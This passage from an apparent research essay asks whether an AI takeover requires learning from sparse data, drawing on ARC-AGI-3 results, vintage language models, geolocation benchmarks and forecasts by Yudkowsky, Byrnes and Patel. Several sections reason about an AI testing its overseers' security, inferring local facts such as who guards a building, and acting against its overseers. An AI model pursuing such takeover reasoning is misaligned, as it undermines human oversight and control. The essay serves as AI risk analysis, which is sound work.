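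The score also leaves out price. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent at a cost of $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The human testers received around $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Because the test counts only actions, a system can use any amount of computing on a single move, and the game stays the same until it makes that move. Passwords and locked doors might also stay the same during that time, but guards and network administrators would not wait.

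The most serious limit is that the games are orderly. The foundation itself notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended. If touching a red block opens a door once, it will do so every time under the same conditions, so a single observation can be enough to learn the rule. Many real questions require more observations. Suppose a message persuades people either 50 or 60 percent of the time. A system would need about 200 attempts to tell which with reasonable confidence. A more intelligent system might design a better experiment, but 20 attempts of this kind would still not be enough.

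The games also put nearly everything important on the screen. A designer chose each game's few thousand cells so that the player could work out the rules, which is not true of the pixels in the apple video. The test also cannot show that a learner is vastly better than people, because every level takes a minimum number of moves even for a player who knows it perfectly. Astra, which cut the number of moves by about half, may already be close to that minimum on some levels.

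Scores near 100 percent also haven't come with equal competence at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The tasks test many abilities at once, so the result is only weak evidence about how fast the models learn. The foundation is now preparing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

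Exploration is much less risky in a game than in a takeover attempt. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules partly by trying things that turned out to be useless or harmful, but the only penalty was a few extra actions, and some of the games have an undo action. A system that tested its overseers' security in the same way could not take back a failed attempt, and each attempt would give somebody a chance to notice it.

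## Language models trained only on old texts

Nobody can be sure how much of what the ARC-AGI-3 models inferred was new to them, because they may have seen some of it in pretraining. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a "vintage language model" only on text from before a chosen date, then asking it for something that people discovered later.

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training a language model only on what people knew by 1911, then testing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, by the Chinese journalist 张 (2026), summarises a *Nature* article by Philip Ball on this and similar tests. According to this summary, Hassabis sees the proposal as a way to examine a general AI's abilities.

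### What people knew by 1911

The test is far easier than inferring general relativity from three frames of a falling apple. A library from 1911 contains centuries of astronomical records, including the drift in Mercury's orbit, and the mathematics of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann and others developed in the nineteenth century. It also contains Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity and his 1907 idea that a person in a closed lift cannot tell gravity from acceleration.

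In 1911 Einstein predicted that the Sun bends starlight, but his figure was only about half the correct one. He needed four more years, and help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, to describe gravity as the curvature of spacetime and find the equations that connect that curvature to matter.

The starlight would make a good exam question. The completed theory gives the bending angle for light that grazes the Sun as

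θ = 4GM/(c²R)

where M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. This comes to 1.75 arcseconds. Einstein's reasoning in 1911 gave a 2 in place of the 4. Mercury's drift would be a weaker check, because its size was already in the astronomy books and a model could adjust a theory to fit it.

Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, had worked out rules for tests like this one. They first presented theirs as a test of superintelligence. In a version from May 2026, with two more authors, they present it as a test of whether AI can produce transformative science. The preprint's procedure is roughly this:

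1. The developers fix the design of their system and how they will train it.
2. Only then does a committee reveal which historical breakthrough the system has to reproduce.
3. The system trains on everything known before the breakthrough and nothing from after it.
4. It receives the questions that troubled scientists at the time, without hints and without any assurance that an answer exists.
5. It may ask for experiments. A separate team supplies the results if people of the period could have carried them out.
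6. It continues until it presents an answer or gives up.

The fifth rule makes the test fair to the machine, since many discoverers relied on experiments. It also means that passing is not necessarily evidence of learning from little data, because the test does not score how many experiments the system requests.

### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, attempted a harder test than Hassabis's with very limited resources. For a project called Machina Mirabilis, he trained a model with 3.3 billion weights on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, including physics texts, and then tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity. Because of the cutoff, its training data included nothing about special relativity or Einstein's lift.

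His prompts made up for some of this by stating the experimental results and the classical assumptions that physicists of the time would have used to interpret them. For general relativity, he also gave the model the lift thought experiment.

Hla's model did best on the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons, but each electron's energy depends on the light's colour, which is hard to explain if light is a continuous wave. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light comes in packets, each with an energy proportional to its frequency. In one answer, the model proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses. 张 describes this as close to the idea of light quanta, but adds that it led to nothing further. Most of the time the model failed, producing plausible language from old physics books without showing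 that it understood how the phenomena were related. Hla also had doubts about the results.

Even the good answer is weak evidence. Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century books discuss his view at length, so the idea of separate pulses need not have been new. Einstein's explanation was useful because it tied the energy of each packet to the light's frequency, a relationship experimenters could check. A reader who already knows the right theory can also pick out the few sentences that resemble it from the many that don't, but nobody could have done that for a model in 1900.

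Silas Barta's complaint about the equation finders applies here too. Someone who writes a prompt that sets an experimental result beside the assumption it contradicts has already done much of the discoverer's work. Einstein, for example, spent years on the thought experiment that Hla's model received in a few lines.

The size of the model matters even more. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared several vintage models, including Hla's, on school science questions and on choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. All the questions are multiple choice, and guessing scores about 25 percent.

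| Model | Text up to | Weights | Easier science | Harder science | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

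The questions are modern, which puts models trained on old texts at a disadvantage. Still, Hla's base model did no better than chance on the harder science questions for schoolchildren. Nobody would expect a person at that level to discover relativity, so the model's failure to do so is almost no evidence of what a strong model could do with the same books.

Twenty-two billion tokens is a lot of text by human standards, about 110 times the language that Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood. At about 4 bits per token, it contains some 4,000 times as many bits as three webcam frames. But that is little text for a language model. DeepSeek's larger V4 model was trained on 1,500 times as much.

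### talkie

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, the largest vintage model so far, in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases from before 1931, mostly in English. That is 20 tokens per weight, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. The developers chose 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright has expired on works up to that year. General relativity was well known by then, so they suggest testing the model on later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines.

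To find out how much the old text holds the model back, the researchers trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and the same amount of computing. The twin did better on average. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the difference, and the two models were similar on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

Levine and colleagues suspect that part of the remaining difference comes from bad transcription. Every page had to go through optical character recognition, software that turns a scanned image into text and often garbles it. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City became "Emerald Cit4". In their experiments, a model trained on such transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on the same books typed out by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70 percent.

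Misread characters probably do more damage in physics texts than in the average text. A reader can guess what "Cit4" should be, but may have no clue to what a misread exponent in an equation should be. English collections also leave out most of what physicists wrote in German, the language of Einstein's papers on relativity. Luo and colleagues' TypewriterLM has a cutoff of 1913, close to the one Hassabis proposed, but nearly 98 percent of its 54 billion tokens come from Harvard's library books, and 0.13 percent come from papers of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences.

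Levine and colleagues planned to follow talkie with a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but in September their project's page still described it as planned. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark from that month on how well models represent the past, tested the talkie model with 13 billion weights. When the benchmark measured the probability each model assigned to the authentic answers, talkie's base version came first in every category. When models had to write out answers, talkie's chat version scored 22.6 on knowledge, compared with 94.4 for Kimi K3 and 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. So talkie has learned the writing style of its period much better than what people knew then.

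### Facts from after the cutoff

A vintage model is only useful for this purpose if its training text ends at the cutoff, and talkie's includes some later text. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal. It can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to 张, it can sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

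The leaks have ordinary causes. A library catalogue may give the wrong date for a book, or a reprint of an old work may have a modern introduction. Luo and colleagues removed ownership stamps, web addresses and editors' credits from their corpus, and they mention another vintage model that still prints "Digitized by Google". Newer transcription software makes fewer errors, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old pages.

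talkie's developers looked for the cutoff in another way. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times* and measured how improbable the model found each one, in bits per byte of text. Its surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise after the cutoff in vintage models, while a modern model, Llama 3.1, was about equally surprised by events from every period. The leaks are therefore small compared with what the models don't know.

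Even a small leak of later text into the training data can invalidate a test of whether a model can make a discovery. A stray footnote of 25 tokens holds about 100 bits, which by the bit arithmetic could make a theory up to 2¹⁰⁰ times more probable. A single sentence saying that matter curves space would give the model the idea that took Einstein years to reach, and an average over 5,000 events would not reveal that the sentence was there.

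Modern models also bring in later knowledge. A base model only continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions, usually with examples or grades from another AI. Levine and colleagues built their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade talkie's answers, and finally trained talkie on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. They accept that this influences the model anachronistically. After such training, an earlier version answered in numbered lists like those in web articles.

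In a test of discovery, a modern grader can cause a more serious problem than odd style. If the grader has learned relativity, it may give higher scores to answers that resemble the theory, and training will push the model towards those answers even though it has never read about relativity. A modern grader can also be too lenient when deciding at the end whether a vague answer counts as a success.

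Luo and colleagues took stricter precautions. Apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this", every word in their model's training answers had to appear in the old passage the answer was based on. But like every vintage chatbot so far, theirs had some modern help. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, which people then checked, and a language model judged which examples to keep.

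### Programming without computers

The cleanest result from talkie comes from a test of Python programming, which hardly needs a perfect cutoff. Nobody in 1930 had seen a digital computer, let alone Python, a programming language from 1991. Levine and colleagues put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples and asked vintage models of several sizes to write new ones. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem, and the researchers counted the problems it solved at least once.

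The vintage models did far worse than modern ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with more training computation. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed one plus sign to a minus.

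The researchers think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model with 100 attempts could also make a plausible one-character change by luck. The experiment does establish that a model can learn a little of a new formal language from a few examples in context. Pretraining almost certainly had not covered this task, which can't be guaranteed for the Kalamang and ARC-AGI-3 tests. talkie's marginal efficiency on the task is low, but given the upward trend, a larger vintage model would probably do better.

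### How little data did Einstein have?

In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that size will be enough. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a general rule in many observations, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction proposes a new explanation. He argues that Einstein had too few observations to reach general relativity by induction and could not have deduced its starting assumptions, so he must have reached them by abduction. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly do the deductions if given those assumptions, but that it is "structurally incapable" of the abduction that produced them.

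If this history is right, Einstein reached a deep theory with hardly any new data, which seems to make him the best possible example for the sparse-data premise. Yudkowsky had argued almost the opposite in *Einstein's Arrogance*, saying that Einstein must already have had plenty of evidence.

The disagreement is partly about which observations to count. Few observations contradicted Newton's theory, and Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that Einstein started from principles rather than from Mercury's orbit. But his theory had to match Newton's wherever Newton's worked, agree with special relativity and explain why all objects fall at the same rate. Around 1890 the physicist Loránd Eötvös had confirmed that last fact to about one part in 20 million. Each requirement rests on many observations and rules out a vast number of possible equations.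 Einstein needed little new data because earlier scientists had condensed so much old data into a few principles, which a learner with only a webcam would not have.

Zahavy's claim about structure seems too strong given ARC-AGI-3. Working out a game's hidden rules from a few dozen frames is small-scale abduction. But those rules use familiar ideas like doors and gravity, while general relativity required a new idea of gravity.

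Shalyt and colleagues argue that new ideas are easy to come up with, and that the hard part is judging which of them are worth years of work. Good physicists rarely write down how they make that judgement, so a model has little to learn it from. As of July 2026, Shalyt and colleagues knew of no AI discovery that had introduced a new physical principle or mathematical framework.

Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT, who worked on the experiment with ten million solar systems, also thinks that current models can't infer general laws from sparse data. But he was impressed when an AI disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026. 张 reports that he called it real conceptual progress because the AI had introduced small new abstractions, though it still combined ideas that mathematicians had already published. AI mathematics has advanced a lot since these experts gave their opinions,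 so their doubts may soon be out of date.

### The supply of old text

Neither Hla's model nor talkie can settle the argument. The obvious remedy is a much larger vintage model, but there is too little old text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT of 2022. A trillion tokens is about a thirtieth of what DeepSeek used, and a cutoff of 1911 would leave less. With today's training methods, a model with a 1911 cutoff would be years behind the ones that learned unfamiliar games in a few moves. To run the test properly, a developer would first need to make training from scratch much more sample-efficient, so that the 1911 model had comparable abilities.

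Benrimoh and colleagues recognised a version of this problem, writing that a system that fails on the smaller records of the past might still make great discoveries with today's data. But they noted that human brains manage without enormous amounts of text, and expect at least some future superintelligences to pass.

Other tests could use the strongest models available. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms and ask modern models to solve them. A model might still recognise a famous idea, and it would almost certainly recognise general relativity. Shalyt and colleagues suggest building artificial worlds with hidden laws and testing whether an AI can find simple theories for them. Those laws wouldn't appear in any old book, and researchers could also control how many observations the AI gets, which they can't do in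 a historical test.

No vintage model has yet rediscovered a major theory, and a success would support only part of the premise. It would mean that a machine could derive new physics from existing texts without new experiments, which would give a developer who relied on keeping a system away from laboratories reason to worry. But those texts would still contain billions of words of other people's observations, so the result would not give a developer who also withheld the texts any reason to worry.

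## Whether a takeover still depends on learning from little data

Companies train leading AI models on much of what people have written, including physics textbooks, software manuals and accounts of how governments work, whereas the superintelligence in Yudkowsky's 2008 webcam example started with almost no knowledge of the world. A takeover scenario that begins with a current model may therefore not need to assume that the system can learn from very little data.

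### What is left to find out

An AI that tried to seize control would need to know a great deal about computers, organisations and people. Most of the general knowledge it would need is published, so current models have already learned much of it. The AI would still have to work out where it is, whom it is dealing with and what has changed since its training data ended.

Answering those questions can take very little information. Picking out one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits. Placing a photograph within 25 kilometres of the right spot on the Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land takes about 16 bits, if every spot is equally likely at the start. A theory of gravity that fills one kilobyte takes 8,192 bits.

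Pretraining also makes each observation more useful. A road marking helps a viewer work out where a photograph was taken only if the viewer knows how different countries paint their roads. In Bayes' rule, this knowledge is the term P(D | H), the probability of the observation under each hypothesis. A system that had seen only a webcam feed would have to learn those probabilities as well as the answer, while a widely trained model already has rough values for many of them.

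If this argument is right, it hardly matters how inefficiently pretraining used data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who has to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train such a person, because they would grow old early in the training and could then work on only one project at a time. A company can afford to train a model this way because it spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

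Quick learning still matters, but a takeover would require much less of it than the original premise assumed. A system with broad knowledge only has to infer a limited number of missing facts from limited evidence. The Kalamang and ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that models can already do this in some settings.

### Where was this photograph taken?

Locating a photograph is a good test of how much a widely trained model can infer from one observation. In the game GeoGuessr, players see a scene from Google Street View and mark its likely location on a map. In *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander gave OpenAI's o3 much harder pictures, one from Street View and the rest his own unpublished photographs. He removed any hidden location data, flipped every picture left to right and, in a long prompt, instructed o3 to weigh several candidate places.

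Given a photo of a bare plain near the border of Texas and New Mexico, o3 named the right region, though its exact guess was about 110 miles off. It correctly guessed that a photo of a homemade flag among some rocks was taken near Gorak Shep, high in the Nepalese Himalayas. It did badly on the others, guessing Ohio for a dorm room in California, the Pacific Northwest for a patch of Michigan lawn, and Minnesota for a Michigan house. The Mekong River was its fourth guess for a photo of the river that Alexander had cropped to a brown rectangle.

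Several of these failures occurred because different places can look alike. When Alexander looked up the street in Minnesota, it closely resembled his old neighbourhood. Even a better reasoner would struggle to tell two places apart from nearly identical pictures. Alexander at first felt like a chimpanzee watching a helicopter, faced with an ability he could not have imagined. He ended slightly calmer because o3 seemed to rely on cues that people understand, such as plants, rocks and the colour of the sky.

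Other people's tests had mixed results. In *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, Willison describes a five-round match between o3 and Sam Patterson, who ranked just below the game's top division. o3 won narrowly, although Patterson had the better guess in three rounds. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, a reader reports that o3 found the exact location of a French town square but took more than 15 minutes, five of them spent on a partly hidden shop name that a person would have worked out at once.

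OpenAI may also have trained o3 on this kind of task. When one user sent it five landscape photographs with only the words "This picture was taken", it started guessing where and when in three cases. If OpenAI did train it for this, the tests are weaker evidence of how o3 would handle a question it wasn't trained for.

Later tests are larger and include better comparisons with people. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) used 500 Street View scenes and three champion players. *GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) let models turn and move through streets in 100 cities, and compared them with six beginner or intermediate volunteers. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 42 rounds from the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr World Cup finals.

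| Test | Model | Model's result | People's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talreja and colleagues, correct country | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 90%, 97% and 97% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, median error | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 5 km | 996 km |
| Mao and colleagues, average points out of 5,000 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 4,352 | 4,770 |

So the best models in these tests were far ahead of casual players and slightly behind champions. The points in the last row fall with distance according to

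S = 5000 × e^(−10d / 14,917)

where d is the error in kilometres. The model's average corresponds to an error of about 207 kilometres and the finalists' to about 70. The comparison is rough. The finalists had one minute per round and the use of a map, and their figure takes the better of two players' guesses each time. The models had up to 40 steps but no map.

Claude Opus 4.8 did better when it could not move. It averaged 4,646 points from a single panorama, equivalent to an error of about 110 kilometres, and typically looked at less than a third of the full view around the camera. This is the clearest measured case here of a model inferring a lot from one observation.

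However, accuracy depends heavily on the pictures. According to *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 placed 38 percent of one set of photographs within 25 kilometres of where they were taken, but only 18 percent of another set. *Not Where You Think* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, using a method designed to draw out locations, placed 58 percent of the paper's images within 25 kilometres and 26 percent within one kilometre.

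Strong expectations can also mislead. Mukherjee and colleagues found that models were poor at correcting a wrong first guess as they explored. Talreja and colleagues found that models tended to jump to a conclusion and then justify it, sometimes with details that were not in the picture. In 2025, the investigative group Bellingcat tested models on 20 of its own holiday photographs (*Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*). GPT-5 did worse than OpenAI's older o4-mini-high, and even the best system, Google's AI Mode, was sometimes confidently wrong. A confident mistake that loses only a few points in a game could expose a system acting against its overseers.

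Mao and colleagues also asked about things near the starting point but out of sight, such as the name on a shop or the number of objects along a street. No model answered more than 35 percent of these questions correctly, and the models best at locating a scene were often not the best at exploring it. Yet a widely trained system would still have to find local facts like these. Mao and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, which explores unfamiliar games very efficiently, so the weakness may already be smaller.

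Models can infer facts about people from text in a similar way. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 comments from real Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, age and income. One example mentioned waiting for a "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' labels about 85 percent of the time. People had worked out those labels with the help of a search engine, so the test did not show that GPT-4 could infer things a careful reader would miss. Its main advantage was being much faster and cheaper.

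### What published text leaves out

Some of the knowledge a model lacks follows from what people have already written, most clearly in mathematics. The AI that disproved a conjecture of Erdős in May 2026 had trained on the existing literature and needed no new observations, because the definitions and axioms already determine the answer. This is strong evidence that reasoning can sometimes replace observation, but a proof cannot establish facts such as who is on duty in a particular building tonight.

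Training data may lack skills as well as facts. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that for most kinds of work, the Internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the job. Training on such text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because the code is the work itself. Reed concludes that better sample efficiency would not solve the problem, because even a huge improvement doesn't help when there is no relevant data.

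That seems too strong for a system that can observe and act. GPT-6 Astra had no record of anyone playing the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, but it learned them as it played. Reed considers a similar reply, that an AI might develop superhuman learning ability inside a data centre and then learn everything else soon after leaving it. He doubts this because its developers, whether human or AI, would need a wide range of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. Astra's result, which came four months after his essay, weakens this objection. But the games gave Astra instant and reliable feedback, which it would not get from a negotiation or a business.

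Reed has a better point about information that does not exist yet. Nobody can look up how customers will respond to a new product before anyone has offered it to them. A simulation does not help much, because whoever builds it would already have to know the customers' preferences.

Even complete knowledge of the rules may not be enough to predict what will happen. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point to chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the starting error is δ and it grows at a rate λ, a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size Δ, after a time

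T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only ten days, and no amount of intelligence can recover the lost information. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people precisely over a long period.

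Nobody knows how far chaos in single neurons affects a whole person's behaviour. Averages can also stay predictable when individual outcomes do not. Unpredictability would therefore hinder an AI less if it needed to persuade some people out of many than if it needed to control a particular person.

### Waiting for experiments

In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that a very fast thinker would sometimes have to wait for experimental results. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster.

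They still expect this limit to be weak, because better thinking reduces the number of experiments needed. An AI might notice that earlier observations already contain the answer, or replace a slow test with many quick ones. It might also prepare for several possible answers. The first GPS satellites, they write, carried both a clock setting that used Einstein's theory and one that did not, so the engineers did not have to settle the question before the launch.

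Einstein, their example of how much a good thinker can deduce from little data, built on centuries of other people's observations. He is therefore a better model for an AI that has read the literature than for one with only a webcam.

Their other main example, the Human Genome Project, supports their argument less than they suggest. The project came in $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, but it still took about 13 of the planned 15 years. A faster-thinking team might have found the better methods sooner, though we can't tell from this example how much sooner.

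The AI's need to run experiments would protect against some kinds of takeover more than others. If a takeover required a new technology, the AI would probably need equipment, materials and time, and somebody might notice. If it relied on existing software and institutions, the need for laboratory work would hardly slow it down. In that case, the remaining uncertainty would be about particular people and defences.

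### How suddenly the danger could arise

Yudkowsky restated in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that systems much smarter than people could learn from less evidence than people need, and wrote that the theoretical limits seem very high. His example was AlphaZero's rapid mastery of the board game Go.

AlphaZero only weakly supports the general claim, since it had the complete rules of Go. But the claim is far more modest than the sentence about the apple, and Astra's play in unfamiliar games is consistent with it. If the claim also holds outside games, overseers cannot assume that an AI will need as long as they would to understand a new situation, though this does not imply that the AI will need almost no data.

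Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a more abrupt change. He predicts that language models will never become superintelligent and that someone will instead discover a much better learning algorithm, similar to the brain's. He thinks it might take no more than 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence, while *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, allows millions. Since Byrnes also expects training to need very little computing power, he estimates that tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was known.

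In that case, the sample efficiency of today's models would give almost no warning, and withholding large text collections would offer little protection. The new system would still need experience. If it learned as efficiently as a person, it would need roughly what a person gets in childhood and at school. It could process recordings faster than real time, but it could not speed up conversations with people or most physical experiments.

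The brain is good evidence that such a learner can exist, but much weaker evidence that one is at most 30 person-years of research away. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise large profits. To show that good ideas can stay hidden for a long time, he cites wheeled suitcases and the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had long resisted proof despite a million-dollar prize. But the AI result on Erdős's conjecture makes his expectation that language models will be no more than ordinary research tools in the search for a better algorithm less plausible.

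The LessWrong essay on the sample-efficiency gap agrees that better learning methods are coming, but predicts that they will use more computing power. The most capable systems would then still come from organisations with large data centres, and governments could still monitor large training runs. Progress would probably be uneven, with superhuman programmers arriving well before systems that remember and learn from their own experience. This would give people more warning than Byrnes expects. The warning would not keep them safe indefinitely, since the essay argues that models could be extremely disruptive even if they always needed 100 times as much data as people.

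Patel likewise thinks that inefficient learners can automate much work, because developers can add common tasks to the training data one by one. Jobs that keep presenting unfamiliar problems are harder to automate, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. His essay is about jobs, but its argument also bears on takeover. If models mostly become good at what developers train them to do, dangerous abilities should appear gradually, and developers can influence which ones appear by choosing the training tasks. That control is incomplete because programming and persuasion, which are valuable for ordinary work, would also be useful in a takeover.

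Reed's view implies an even slower route. If AI has to learn most skills through use in the real economy, a superintelligence cannot emerge unnoticed from a data centre, and whoever holds the data on a kind of work can influence whether AI learns it. But each new use of AI supplies some of the missing data, so this protection shrinks as businesses adopt AI.

A gradual route could also lead to a sudden change. According to Patel, the leading companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Programming is one of the skills they have the most data for, so they might automate AI research while their models are still poor at many other kinds of work. If the automated researchers then found an algorithm like the one Byrnes expects, the remaining gaps in the models' training would protect people for much less time.
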